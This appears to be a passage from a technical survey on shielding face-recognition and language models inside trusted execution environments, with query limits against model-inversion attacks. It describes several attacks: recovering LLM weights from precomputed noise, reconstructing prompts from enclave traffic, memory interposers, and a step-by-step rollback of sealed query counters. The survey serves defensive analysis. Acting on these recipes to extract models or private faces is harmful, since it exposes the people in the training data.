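None of these experiments measured inversion, but the stealing results are still relevant because an attacker with few queries works from a surrogate. Li and colleagues' SMILE attack got a useful start even from a very inaccurate surrogate. One built from most of the company's real layers should work much better, so inversion against a partly shielded model is probably more like white-box inversion than like an attack that uses only the model's answers. How much more is unknown until someone tests it. With TEESlice,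 the exposed part was not trained on any photograph of Anna, so the attacker should have only the answers to work from.

### Leaving the weights outside in disguise

A different approach puts the whole network outside the enclave in scrambled form. In Amulet, the enclave multiplies each weight matrix W by two secret random matrices:

W̃ = P · W · Q

The GPU receives only the scrambled weights, W̃ = P·W·Q. To compute W·x for a single layer, the enclave sends Q⁻¹·x to the GPU, which returns W̃·Q⁻¹·x. This equals P·W·x, and the enclave then removes P. Amulet extends this to a full network, including the non-linear steps, so data crosses the enclave's boundary only twice per query. Mao and colleagues measured a running time 2.8 to 4.8 times that of an unprotected model, which is eight to nine times faster than running the whole model inside the enclave. They also give a proof that the scrambled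 weights reveal nothing about the originals.

Proofs matter here because looser schemes have often failed. Mao and colleagues list seven earlier systems, including SOTER and ShadowNet, as giving the model no privacy. In several of them, the scrambling left patterns in the weights that an attacker could match.

The same trouble has now reached language models. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, looked at systems in which the enclave adds random noise m to the data, the GPU multiplies the result by a scrambled weight matrix W, and the enclave subtracts m·W afterwards. With fresh noise each time, the enclave would have to compute m·W itself, and that is the work it wanted to hand over. Designers get around this by preparing a small set of noise vectors in advance, together with their products, and mixing them:

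m = α₁m₁ + α₂m₂ + … + α_K m_K

Each query uses new multipliers α but the same vectors m₁ to m_K, so all the noise stays within the same K-dimensional subspace, a tiny part of the space the data occupies. An attacker who observes enough traffic between the enclave and the GPU can identify this subspace and cancel the noise.

Saini and colleagues recovered the secrets protecting one layer of Llama 3 8B, a language model with eight billion weights, in about six minutes, and showed that the attack scales to models with 405 billion. They assumed throughout that the enclave itself was secure. The same shortcut also let them get past the checks that SOTER and a similar system, TSQP, use to detect a GPU that returns false results. Their case studies did not include Amulet. They measured the recovery of weights and did not go on to extract training data, though someone who has a language model's weights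 can search it for memorised text with no limit on queries.

The traffic between enclave and GPU can also expose the query. In *SpliTEE*, Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rebuild users' prompts from the intermediate data that a split language model sends to its GPU, and it reached almost 80% accuracy when the data was unmasked. Their defence adds differentially private noise before the data leaves the enclave and removes it afterwards. This protects users' prompts but not against model inversion, because the noise is gone by the time the answer comes out.

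### What it costs to shield the whole model

The figure of 50 times applies to small devices. Server enclaves have far more memory and can include the GPU, so a company that rents a server can usually put the whole model inside the enclave. Three papers measure the effect on language models' performance by comparing protected and unprotected runs on the same type of hardware. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) tested Intel processors and Nvidia's H100 GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested a rented H100. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested the newer B200.

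| Hardware | Measured by | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX, one processor | Chrapek and colleagues | 5–6% slower |
| Intel TDX, one processor | Chrapek and colleagues | 6–11% slower |
| Intel TDX, two processors | Chrapek and colleagues | 12–24% slower |
| Nvidia H100 | Chrapek and colleagues | 4–8% less throughput |
| Nvidia H100 with TDX | Wang and colleagues | 15–18% less throughput, first word 22–28% later |
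| Nvidia B200 with TDX, tuned | Asad and Grunseid | up to about 3% less throughput |
| Nvidia B200 with TDX, stock software | Asad and Grunseid | 30–40% less throughput |
| Eight B200s, training | Asad and Grunseid | 10–13% slower |

Wang and colleagues report throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% relative to the protected speed. The table shows these gaps as 15.0% and 17.5% because it uses the unprotected speed as the baseline. With protection on, the larger of their two models stopped gaining throughput at fewer simultaneous requests. They advise operators to reserve 15% to 25% extra capacity.

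Asad and Grunseid work for a company that sells confidential computing, so they have an interest in reporting a small slowdown, but they explain its source in enough detail for others to check. Arithmetic on the GPU runs at full speed. Each command that the processor sends to the GPU takes about 16 microseconds instead of 3.5, because it now travels over an encrypted channel. In a test program that sent about 181 commands for each step of output, protection made each step take 2.4 times as long. When they recorded the whole step once and replayed it as a single command, the slowdown fell to 4%. This dependence on how the software sends commands to the GPU may partly explain why the studies disagree, but Wang and colleagues did not profile their system closely enough to confirm it.

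All of these tests used language models. The overhead might be higher or lower for a face classifier, which answers in a single pass. On servers, though, the old reason for leaving layers exposed has mostly gone. It remains on phones and laptops, where the new large-memory enclaves are mostly unavailable, as Mao and colleagues note.

### Attacks on the hardware itself

Almost everything so far assumes that the enclave is secure. Zhang and colleagues, Mao and colleagues, and Saini and colleagues all exclude attacks on the enclave from their analyses. In 2025 and 2026, researchers published a series of such attacks on the main server designs.

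Some attacks need physical access to the server. WireTap and Battering RAM, both from 2025, use an interposer, a small device that sits between a server's memory modules and its motherboard. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, says the devices cost $50 to $1,000. Intel acknowledges that both methods can reach SGX's attestation keys.

Those two attacks worked on servers with an older type of memory, DDR4. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, extended the approach to DDR5, which current servers use. Their second-hand equipment cost under $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of around $170,000 for this kind of equipment. They extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines that had Intel's full trusted status. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they took signing keys from inside a confidential virtual machine. They also ran the workload without protection and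 passed Nvidia's attestation by using an attestation from a different computer.

The attacks have a common cause. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), the memory encryption in current server enclaves always turns the same data at the same address into the same scrambled text until the key changes. Someone watching the memory can therefore recognise repeated values without decrypting them. The older SGX for consumer machines varied the encryption on every write and resisted this class of attack. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave that up to raise the limit on protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. The change lets a large model fit in an enclave, but it also makes the enclave weaker against anyone who can open the machine.

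Neither Intel nor AMD intends to fix the weakness behind the TEE.fail attack on existing chips. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement maintains the company's position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD takes the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and plans no mitigations. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them no microcode update could change the encryption. AMD has made at least one exception. Its December 2025 bulletin, *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, offered updates as an additional layer of defence against another flaw that required physical access.

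*TEE Anchor* notes that machines in well-run data centres are harder to tamper with. But building security only protects against outsiders. The operator controls access to the building, so the company still has to trust the cloud provider's staff not to attack the hardware physically.

### Attacks that need only software

A cloud operator, or an intruder with the same privileges, can carry out the next group of attacks without touching the hardware. Vendors promise to prevent attacks of this kind. Most in this group target AMD's SEV-SNP, the current version of its protection for virtual machines.

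- *Fabricked*, by Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026), misleads the processor's security component while the machine is starting up. The attacker can then read and write the victim's memory and forge attestation reports.
- *Staleus* (2026) describes reading and writing memory inside a virtual machine that has passed attestation in full.
- *StackWarp* (2026) describes altering the execution of a protected program, which breaks integrity. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* bulletin describes what appears to be the same flaw and says that AMD has released mitigations.

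AMD designed SEV-SNP so that each firmware version gets its own key for signing attestation reports, and a key stolen from an old version cannot sign for a new one. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root secret from which a chip derives these keys. They did this using software alone on EPYC Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. With the secret they can forge a report for any firmware version, so a customer gains nothing by insisting on fully updated firmware on such a chip. They told AMD about the first half of the attack in January 2026 and the second in April, and AMD published a security brief on the first half.

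Intel's equivalent, TDX, has had a different problem. *OTRO* (2026) summarises an attack called TDXRay, in which a malicious host watches which parts of memory a language model touches as it looks up words. The memory stays encrypted, but the pattern of lookups reveals the text, and the attack rebuilt users' prompts with over 90% similarity. Intel replies in its *TDXRay* (2026) announcement that software inside the enclave can prevent such leaks if its developers follow Intel's guidance on side channels. The attack does not expose the model's weights. This particular leak would not affect the company's face classifier, which has no table of words to look up.

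The closest precedent for losing the model itself is HyperTheft, which a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists as a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by observing encrypted memory.

### How a broken enclave gives up the weights

An attacker who can read the memory of a confidential virtual machine can copy the weights, because the model has to be there in usable form to answer queries. An attacker who can forge an attestation can get the model without access to the company's own server. If they can sign a false quote containing their own encryption key, the company's check succeeds and the company sends them the model.

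To do this, the attacker needs one compromised processor, which can be in a machine they bought. Every genuine chip of the same type looks equally trustworthy unless the company also checks which individual chip it is. Chuang and colleagues recommend this check, either by confirming that the hardware is in a known data centre or by keeping a list of individual processors that may receive secrets. A company that installs its model on its own laptops can keep such a list because it knows which laptops it bought. The list helps less when the attacker is the employee who carries the laptop.

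Buying an interposer can cost more than paying for 100,000 queries to a commercial face service, and using one also takes access to a machine and considerable skill. But an attacker who succeeds no longer needs queries, so a stricter query limit makes the hardware attack more attractive by comparison.

### Why a leak is permanent

Query limits, input filters and noise added to answers are all parts of the program around the model, so they don't protect a copy of the weights. An attacker with a copy can run a white-box attack such as PPA on their own machine for every person the model can identify. The company's query log won't show the attack, because the attacker no longer needs to send queries.

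A failure does less damage if the attacker doesn't copy the weights. An attacker who can alter the enclave's memory might instead switch off a filter or reset the query counter to zero, and restoring an old saved count might have the same effect as a reset. Patching the flaw restores the limit, and the attacker keeps only the answers collected before the patch.

Once an attacker has stolen the weights, a patch protects only the next model. The company can revoke the stolen keys, replace the servers and retrain without Anna's photographs, but the attacker's copy will still contain whatever the model learned from them. Anna can't change her face as she could a stolen password, and it will look much the same for decades.

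If an attacker breaks the enclave and steals the weights, only protection built into the weights remains. This includes differential privacy applied during training, but not private prediction, which applies differential privacy to each answer on the server. The training defences that Li and colleagues tested also remain, but they were much less effective against white-box attacks than against black-box ones.

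## How does an enclave decide who may query, and keep a count that cannot be reset?

Suppose the company allows each laptop 1,000 queries to its face model. The enclave's code has to determine who is querying and how many queries they have already made. Keeping the count is harder, because whenever the enclave stops, the count has to be kept on a disk that the laptop's owner controls.

### Setup and inference in MLCapsule

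MLCapsule, the design in which Hanzlik and colleagues run a provider's model on the customer's own machine, splits the work into two phases. The setup phase happens once:

1. The customer downloads the enclave's code and a service application, an ordinary program that starts the enclave and carries data in and out of it. The customer may even supply this program, since it never handles the weights unencrypted.
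2. The enclave attests to the provider, who checks that the right code is running. The provider can also ask for a login or proof of payment at this point.
3. The provider sends the weights and a threshold, the number of queries this customer may make.
4. The enclave seals everything, and the service application stores the sealed files on the disk.

The inference phase runs for every query:

1. The customer gives a picture to the service application, which restores the enclave and loads the sealed files.
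2. The enclave compares the query count with the threshold. If the customer has used up the allowance, it returns an error.
3. Otherwise it unseals the first layer of the network, computes that layer's output, and moves on to the next, to save protected memory.
4. It returns the answer, and the service application stores the new count.

The account check happens at setup, so a thief who takes the laptop and gets past its login can use whatever remains of the 1,000 queries. Hanzlik and colleagues also designed the threshold for billing, on the model of Google's vision service, which charged $1.50 per 1,000 queries. A billing limit can rise whenever the customer pays, but a limit meant to protect Anna's face must stay fixed.

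The slowdown for each type of layer was measured on a desktop processor with SGX. The times include copying the sealed weights into the enclave and decrypting them.

| Layer | Size | Ordinary program | In the enclave | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 64×224×224 | 66 ms | 80 ms | 1.2 times |
| Convolution | 512×14×14 | 13 ms | 30 ms | 2.3 times |
| Depthwise separable convolution | 64×224×224 | 27 ms | 41 ms | 1.5 times |
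| Depthwise separable convolution | 512×14×14 | 2 ms | 2 ms | none |
| Dense | 256×256 | 0.02 ms | 0.23 ms | 12 times |
| Dense | 2048×2048 | 1.1 ms | 26.9 ms | 25 times |
| Dense | 4096×4096 | 4.6 ms | 96.8 ms | 21 times |

A convolution layer slides a few small filters across the picture, so it has few weights to decrypt but a lot of arithmetic. A dense layer connects every input to every output. The largest one in the table has almost 17 million weights, and the enclave uses each only once per picture. Hanzlik and colleagues suspect the compiler is also partly responsible, because it speeds up ordinary code more than enclave code. Without compiler optimisation, dense layers took about three times as long inside the enclave as outside it.

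Limited memory also slowed the largest dense layer, which at first took a full second because its 64 MB of weights and a sealed copy of the same size did not fit into the 90 MB available. Decrypting the weights in 2 MB pieces cut this to about a tenth of a second.

### Why the company provisions each customer only once

A customer who has used up 1,000 queries could delete the enclave's files and start a new enclave with its counter at zero, but the new enclave would have no weights, and the provider refuses to send them a second time. The limit on the laptop therefore depends partly on a list of customers that the provider keeps on its own server, and someone who can open ten accounts gets ten allowances. A company that gives the model only to its own staff is less exposed to this problem, but it still needs a rule for replacing a broken laptop. The safe rule is to assume that the old allowance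 is spent.

One-time provisioning leaves a gap, because two copies of the same enclave running at once on one laptop have the same seal key and can both open the same sealed file. *ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) describes a forking attack, in which an attacker starts two instances of an enclave and sends updates to one and read requests to the other. With a limit of 1,000 queries, each copy would start its count at zero, so ten copies would answer 10,000 queries in total, although the company sent the weights only once.

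### The rollback attack

An attacker can get the same result with a single copy by restoring an old file. SMILE, the attack that works from a surrogate model, needs about 3,500 queries to reconstruct one person's face. With a limit of 1,000, the owner of the laptop could proceed like this:

1. Copy the sealed file while the count inside it is still zero.
2. Send 1,000 queries.
3. Stop the enclave, put the old file back and start the enclave again.
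4. Repeat until the model has answered 3,500 queries, which takes three restorations.

Sealing does not prevent this, because the old file is genuine. Matetic and colleagues describe the same attack on an account balance. An account holding 300 pays out all of it, the attacker restores the first sealed balance, and the account pays out another 100. A rollback also erases the records of any detector that compares new queries with earlier ones.

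To reset the count, an attacker has to stop the enclave first. Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) point out in *ROLLBACCINE* that a running program can keep a fingerprint of its stored data in protected memory and notice if the data changes. A crash wipes the fingerprint, and the restarted program cannot tell an attack from a power cut.

The owner can also roll back the program. Suppose the company fixes a bug in its counting code and ships the new version. The old version still runs on the laptop and can still open the files it sealed. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) addresses this problem for small connected devices, which could include the company's door camera. Its system, Keyfort, checks the enclave's version number against the latest recorded one and also uses counters to protect against rolled-back data.

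An attacker can sometimes get around a limit by crashing the program, without restoring an old file. Chu and colleagues give the example of a program that allows ten guesses at a PIN. It raises the counter and forces the new value onto the disk before checking the guess. If the programmer leaves out the forced write, an attacker can cut the power after each guess, before the new count reaches the disk. Rollback protection does not help, because the attacker has altered nothing. The MLCapsule diagram lists returning the result before storing the counter. An enclave built in that order would give an uncounted answer to anyone who stopped the program between the two steps, so the count has to be saved first.

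### Hardware counters

A monotonic counter in hardware lets the enclave detect an old copy of the file. Suppose the counter stands at 500 when a query arrives. The enclave raises it to 501, seals the query count together with the number 501, waits until the disk has stored the file, and then answers. After a restart, it reads the counter again and refuses to run if the number in the file doesn't match, as with an old file containing 200. The comparison can also expose a second copy of the enclave, because if two copies advance the same counter, each will find it higher than it left it.

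This works offline, but it is slow. Matetic and colleagues measured SGX's own counters and found that an increment took 80 to 250 milliseconds, depending on the computer, and a read took 60 to 140. A 20-millisecond face check would take at least five times as long if it also had to increment the counter. The memory that holds the counters also wears out, and became unusable after about 1.05 million writes. An enclave that updated its counter every 250 milliseconds would wear it out within days, and one that updated it every minute would do so in two years. A lifetime cap of 10,000 queries uses about 1% of those writes, so wear matters more for a busy door camera than for a laptop with a strict cap.

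Matetic and colleagues also found that reinstalling Intel's platform software, or removing the battery that preserves the computer's startup settings, deletes every counter. If the enclave's code restarts a missing counter from zero, the computer's owner can reset the query limit this way, but if the code refuses to run, an honest customer loses use of the model after a repair that deletes the counters.

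Many machines no longer offer these counters. Intel removed them from its Linux development kit in version 2.9, according to its support page *Unable to find Alternatives to Monotonic Counter Application Programming Interfaces* (last reviewed in August 2021). They remained available on Windows 10. Intel notes elsewhere that server enclaves lack the component that provides them. Some cloud providers instead use the counter in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security chip found in most computers.

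*CRISP* (Hartono, Brito and Fetzer, 2024) uses the replay-protected area of eMMC flash storage for its counter, because the TPM's counter is also slow and short-lived. The eMMC area lasts longer and responds faster than the other off-the-shelf options compared in the paper.

A rate limit of 100 queries a day needs a trusted clock as well as a counter, and Intel removed both from the Linux kit. If the enclave relied on the laptop's own clock, the owner could set the date forward and get the next day's queries early. On the same support page, Intel suggests asking an outside time source through the untrusted application. The enclave must then verify the reply, because the attacker controls the application that delivers it.

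### Fewer writes, and recovery after a crash

Updating a hardware counter at every query is slow. *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) presents PALÆMON, a secret-management service that updates the counter only at startup. The service keeps a version number v in its encrypted database and starts only if v equals the hardware counter c. It then raises c before it accepts any request, so v is lower than c while the service runs, and the two must match again before it can restart. If someone copies the database during the session and restores it later, the copy has the wrong version number and the service will not start.

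Under this rule, a service that loses power mid-session finds v smaller than c when it restarts, and exits. An attacker therefore gains nothing by cutting the power. The drawback is that an employee whose battery dies is also locked out, and the company would have to intervene.

Counters that advance with every update have a milder form of the same problem. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* describes a crash after the counter goes up but before the new state reaches the disk. The hardware counter is then at 501 while the newest file contains 500, exactly as if someone had restored an old file.

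*Ariadne* (Strackx and Piessens, 2016) describes a scheme designed to keep a count that cannot be reset, while wearing out permanent memory as little as possible. Each update changes a single bit of that memory, the theoretical minimum. Ordinary binary counting often changes more, such as four bits when going from 7 (0111) to 8 (1000). A Gray code avoids this by ordering the numbers so that neighbours differ in one bit.

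Ariadne gives three guarantees. An attacker cannot present old state as current. Once the protected program has accepted an input, it either continues with that input or never advances. A sudden loss of power never leaves the system permanently stuck.

In model inversion, the guarantee about inputs stops an attacker from submitting a face, cutting the power once the answer appears, and using the same place in the count for a different face. After the crash, the attacker can continue only by resubmitting the same face, which yields an answer they already have.

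*Memoir* describes another way to achieve this, in which the system keeps a short summary of all past requests in protected memory and permits only safe replays after a crash. It requires the protected program to be deterministic, meaning the same request always produces the same answer. An enclave that adds random noise to its answers must therefore reproduce the same noise on replay. Otherwise, an attacker could repeatedly crash the enclave and replay a query on the same picture, then average away the noise.

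Other systems accept a little rollback in exchange for speed. Cloud platforms restart services often, and each restart gives an attacker a chance to undo recent state. Hartono and colleagues can limit this rollback to a fixed, short period. That may be enough for a database, but it is riskier for a query limit. If the attacker can undo the last second of counting and the model answers 100 queries a second, every restart could allow 100 uncounted queries, and the time limit itself does not restrict the number of restarts.

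### Groups of enclaves that store one another's counters

Matetic and colleagues argued that a single machine cannot prevent rollback efficiently, so in their system, ROTE, each computer in a group runs a small enclave that stores counters for the others. The company's group might be a few office servers and the laptops connected to them.

When the enclave on Anna's laptop answers a query, it raises its counter and sends the signed new value to the other enclaves in the group. They store the value and send back an echo. The laptop's enclave checks the echoes and returns them, waits for a final confirmation, and seals its new state. After a restart, it requests the highest value the group holds and compares it with the sealed state on its disk.

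The size of the group depends on how many failures it has to survive:

n = f + 2u + 1

Here f is the number of machines whose enclaves an attacker has broken, and u is the number that may be unreachable at any time. To tolerate one broken enclave and one unreachable machine, the company needs four machines. Each update and each check must reach three of them. Any two sets of three overlap in at least two machines. At most one of those is compromised, so at least one honest machine in the overlap has the latest count.

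On a local network, an update took one to two milliseconds, about a hundredth of the time an SGX counter takes, and did not wear out any hardware counter. Over long distances, updates took hundreds of milliseconds. The remaining attack is to reset the entire group to its initial state at once, so the customer whose queries the group counts must not own all of its machines. An offline laptop can't reach the group, so the company has to either block it or trust its disk until it reconnects.

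### Confidential virtual machines

The disk of a confidential virtual machine can be rolled back, just as a laptop's can. Chu and colleagues built Rollbaccine so that a company could protect existing software without rewriting it. Rollbaccine runs beneath the file system and intercepts every write to the disk. It encrypts each write, keeps a fingerprint of it in protected memory and sends a copy to one or more backup machines, which also run in enclaves.

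Programs already mark the writes that must survive a crash. Rollbaccine waits for the backups to confirm those writes and copies the rest in the background. After a crash, the restarted machine finds the most up-to-date backup, compares its own disk with the fingerprints stored there, and replaces any stale data. It also takes a new identity, so that an attacker who faked the old machine's crash cannot keep both in service.

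The slowdown depends on how often a program needs a safe write. On a standard test of the PostgreSQL database, throughput fell by 15% and latency rose by 19%. A simulated mail server, which constantly forces its data to disk, lost 71% of its throughput and took 2.7 times as long per operation. A query counter that saves before every answer behaves more like the mail server. The absolute delay may still be small, since a round trip between two machines in the same Azure region took 0.3 milliseconds.

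Chu and colleagues distinguish rollback detection, where a system detects the attack and halts, from rollback resistance, where it recovers the lost data and continues running. Rollbaccine recovers when the attacker is a rogue employee who controls a limited number of machines. If the cloud provider controls all of them, the system can only halt. To recover in that case too, they placed the backup with a second provider, which added a 23-millisecond round trip between Azure and Google.

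This kind of protection can interfere with ordinary maintenance. An administrator sometimes needs to restore an earlier copy after a faulty update, and strict systems treat that as an attack. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) proposes Rebound, a framework that allows only the restorations that a stated policy authorises. For the face model, the policy should let an administrator restore the software and weights but not the query counts.

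When an enclave moves to another server, its hardware counters do not move with it. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) presents a system, TALOS, that transfers the old counter value as an offset. For example, if a customer made 700 queries on the first server, the counter on the second server starts at zero and the enclave adds 700 to every reading. If the offset fails to load correctly, the process terminates.

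### Releasing the key only to approved code

In a rented cloud, the company can leave the encrypted weights on the provider's disk and control only the decryption key. A key service holds the key and releases it to a virtual machine only if the machine's quote satisfies a written policy. The policy might require a particular code measurement, up-to-date firmware and a processor on a list of known ones.

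The company can have someone else check the quotes, for example through Intel's paid online service, Trust Authority, or set up its own checks with software Intel offers. Intel's *SGX Attestation Service Utilizing EPID* records that Intel closed its older attestation service on 2 April 2025, and that its more recent products support only the newer method. A system built around the old service, as an SGX design from the late 2010s might be, needs a new attestation step before it can provision anyone.

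Chu and colleagues report that Google's Confidential Space, Azure's Confidential Containers and Amazon's Bottlerocket check the integrity of the code at launch. This check does not show whether the data is current. A policy based only on the code will release the key to an enclave that runs the approved code but has loaded last week's query count.

The company could close this gap by requiring a fresh key release at every start. Suppose the cap is 10,000 queries per customer and the company's key service tracks how many remain. Each release subtracts 100 from that number and permits the enclave to answer 100 queries. The enclave holds both the key and its running count in protected memory and never seals either. Restoring an old file then cannot reset the count, because the count is never on disk. Starting a second copy or restarting after a crash uses up another 100 queries, even if the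 customer has not finished the previous batch.

This resembles the online sign-off that Schlögl and Böhme mention, done in batches so that a laptop can work offline for up to 100 queries. It also lets the company cut off a stolen laptop by refusing the next key release. But the laptop must be online whenever the enclave starts, which gives up part of the convenience MLCapsule was meant to provide. The key service also becomes the main target for attack. An attacker with a forged quote could still get the key, and the service's records need protection from rollback if they sit on a rented machine.

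### Several enclaves, one count

A busy service runs many copies of the model at once. If five servers each allow an account 10,000 queries, a user who spreads queries across them gets 50,000, so the servers must share one count per account.

Servers that share that total must read and raise it in a single step that no other server can interrupt. Otherwise, two servers might both read 9,999, both write 10,000 and both answer, so that two answers add only one to the count. An attacker could cause this deliberately by sending many queries at once. Chockler and Gotsman study how to build reliable shared storage from machines whose disks an attacker may roll back, but that storage handles reads and writes as separate steps, so it is not enough for a query counter.

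One way to keep a count that cannot be reset is to store it in a replicated database whose machines agree on the order of all updates. Microsoft's CCF, which Rollbaccine (Chu et al.) uses to coordinate recovery, is one such database that runs in enclaves and resists rollback. If every query waited for the database to update the count, the delay within one region would probably be small next to a 20-millisecond face check. Between two cloud providers, the 23-millisecond round trip alone would more than double the time of the check.

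Handing out queries in batches of 100 avoids most of that delay and keeps the total exact, because the store subtracts each batch before any server can use it. However, a customer may reach the cap early. For example, five servers with unfinished batches could together hold almost 500 unused queries.

The company also has to stop an intruder from starting extra servers that never consult the store. *A Last-Level Defense for Application Integrity and Confidentiality* (Fernandez, Brito and colleagues, 2023) controls the number of running copies with leases that enclaves enforce. A lease is a permission that expires, so a copy that loses contact has to stop once its lease runs out. If the company ties the release of the weights' key to a lease, an unregistered copy of the approved code can start but cannot decrypt the weights.

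## How low must a query limit be to stop an inversion attack?

A query counter that nobody can reset still has to stop at some number, and the published attacks show which numbers are too high. SMILE, the attack that trains a surrogate on the model's scores, sends 2,500 generated faces once and then about 1,000 queries for each person. Reconstructing N people therefore takes

Q(N) = 2,500 + 1,000 · N

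queries, which comes to 3,500 for one person, 12,500 for ten and 52,500 for fifty.

Suppose the company allows each account 100 queries a day. One account then needs 35 days to reconstruct Anna's face and 525 days to reconstruct the faces of fifty employees. An attacker with 525 accounts could reconstruct all fifty faces in a day. Price is no obstacle either, since at a tenth of a cent per query, Anna's face costs $3.50 and all fifty cost $52.50.

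### The same arithmetic for other attacks

The number of queries BREP-MI needs, using only the model's predicted labels, depends on when the attacker stops. Kahla and colleagues give 10,000 to 16,000 queries for a good picture. Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer*, ran BREP-MI in the same setting and counted about 18 million queries, including those that find a starting face, or roughly 60,000 for each of the 300 people in the CelebA test.

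The two figures are compatible. Most searches reached a sphere of radius 12.55, after 747 rounds on average. A run ends after 1,000 unsuccessful rounds, which bring the total to about 56,000 queries.

The published query counts for RLBMI, the reinforcement-learning attack on scores, are 80,000 and 40,000. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Black-Box Model Inversion Attacks* (2023), which introduced it, describes 40,000 training episodes of one step each. Every step looks up the scores of two images, for a total of 80,000 queries. At the published settings the two images are identical, so an attacker who saves the first answer needs only 40,000.

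Nguyen and colleagues' own attack, LOKT, also works from labels alone. It trains a face generator and a surrogate together, and the target model labels every generated face. This takes 12.16 million queries, plus 500,000 more for the most accurate version. The attacker then runs a white-box attack on the surrogate without querying the target again. LOKT reached 94% attack accuracy on CelebA, where BREP-MI reached 74%. When the target labelled only public photographs, which took fewer queries, attacking the resulting surrogate gave 6% accuracy.

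| Attack | Queries for 1 person | Queries for 50 people | Account-days for 1, at 100 a day | Account-days for 50 | Price for 1, at $0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMILE | 3,500 | 52,500 | 35 | 525 | $3.50 |
| BREP-MI, to a good picture | 10,000–16,000 | 500,000–800,000 | 100–160 | 5,000–8,000 | $10–16 |
| BREP-MI, full run | 60,000 | 3 million | 600 | 30,000 | $60 |
| RLBMI, reusing answers | 40,000 | 2 million | 400 | 20,000 | $40 |
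| RLBMI, as counted by Li and colleagues | 80,000 | 4 million | 800 | 40,000 | $80 |
| LOKT | 12.66 million | 12.66 million | 126,600 | 126,600 | $12,660 |

Most of the tests behind the lower rows used pictures of 64 by 64 pixels. Torp and colleagues note that researchers have mostly evaluated black-box and label-only attacks at low resolution. When Nguyen and colleagues doubled the width and height of the pictures for one type of network, BREP-MI's accuracy fell from 71% to 50% and LOKT's from 92% to 71%. The SMILE row is the best guide for setting a limit, because Li and colleagues tested it on larger pictures and on models that recognise thousands of people.

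### What a lower cap buys

A cap of 3,499 queries would stop a single account from completing SMILE, but the attacker would still have a partial result. Kahla and colleagues recorded how BREP-MI's accuracy grew as its sphere expanded, and multiplying their average round counts by 32 gives the average number of queries for each stage.

| Average queries used | Attack accuracy on CelebA |
|---|---|
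| 1,200 | 23% |
| 2,000 | 30% |
| 3,300 | 45% |
| 5,000 | 56% |
| 7,400 | 64% |
| 10,800 | 72% |
| 16,100 | 78% |

There is no threshold in these numbers below which the attack fails. They also exclude the queries needed to find a starting face. For a model of 1,000 people, that search would take about 1,000 random faces if the model returned every name equally often, and many more for the rarer names. However, the query counts are averages, so a strict cap would cut off the slower searches and make the attack less accurate than in the table.

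A cap just under 3,500 queries doesn't stop the label-only attack that Li and colleagues ran on the most exposed people, which needs only 2,500 in total. A much smaller cap might, because an attacker with 500 queries learns little about who is easy to expose. Li and colleagues compared the 2,000 people who came up most often in 40,000 generated faces with the 2,000 who came up most often in smaller samples. With a sample of 2,500 faces, the two lists shared at least half their names. With 500 faces they shared about a third, compared with the 23% expected by chance.

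A cap meant to stop one account from reconstructing a chosen person probably has to be below 1,000 queries in total. Nobody in this literature has tested whether 500 is low enough. The cap needed also depends on how many people the model covers. RLBMI's accuracy peaked after 25,000 episodes on a model of 50 people and after 36,000 on a model of 200. SMILE's 2,500 faces average 0.3 per person on a model of 8,631 people, but would average 12.5 per person for a company with 200 staff, so an attack on a small company might work with an even smaller first stage.

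Defences applied during a model's training can reduce an attack's accuracy rather than limit its queries. BREP-MI used about as many queries against a model trained with BiDO as against an undefended one (18.4 million and 18.0 million), but the attack's accuracy fell from 74% to 37%. A company can combine a defence like this with a query cap, which then needs to provide less of the protection.

### Rate limits and lifetime caps

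A rate limit slows an attack, but the total number of queries can keep growing unless there is also a lifetime cap. At 100 queries a day, an account can send 36,500 queries in a year, enough for SMILE to reconstruct 34 people. To keep the year's total under 3,500, the company could allow at most nine queries a day.

Commercial services tend to limit queries over much shorter periods. Kahla and colleagues mention that Google's vision service limits queries per minute and that other services may ban users who send unusually many. A limit of 60 a minute would let SMILE reconstruct Anna in about an hour and fifty people in under 15 hours. At that rate, a full run of BREP-MI against one person would take 17 hours. Limits like this protect a provider's servers from overload but do very little to protect the people in the training data from inversion.

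Honest customers also run into a lifetime cap. An employee who unlocks a laptop with the face model ten times a day uses 1,000 queries in 100 working days and 2,500 in a year. A door camera that checks 200 people four times a day passes 3,500 queries before the end of its first week. Over a long enough period, a company that only counts queries can't tell ordinary use of a face model from an attack.

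Lifetime caps suit services that each customer uses only occasionally. A website that checks a new customer's photograph once, with a few retries for bad lighting, could allow ten queries per account and inconvenience almost nobody.

For everyone else, the company has to renew the allowance at some point, but it shouldn't reset the count when it releases a retrained model. The new model has probably learned from the same photographs of Anna, and the attacker still has the best face from the old one, which should be a good starting point. The count should carry over for as long as Anna's photographs stay in the training set.

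### Each further victim costs less

SMILE reuses its surrogate across victims, so the average number of queries per person falls from 3,500 for one victim to 1,250 for ten and 1,050 for fifty. A cap of 10,000 queries therefore allows seven reconstructions, though it is only about three times the number needed for one.

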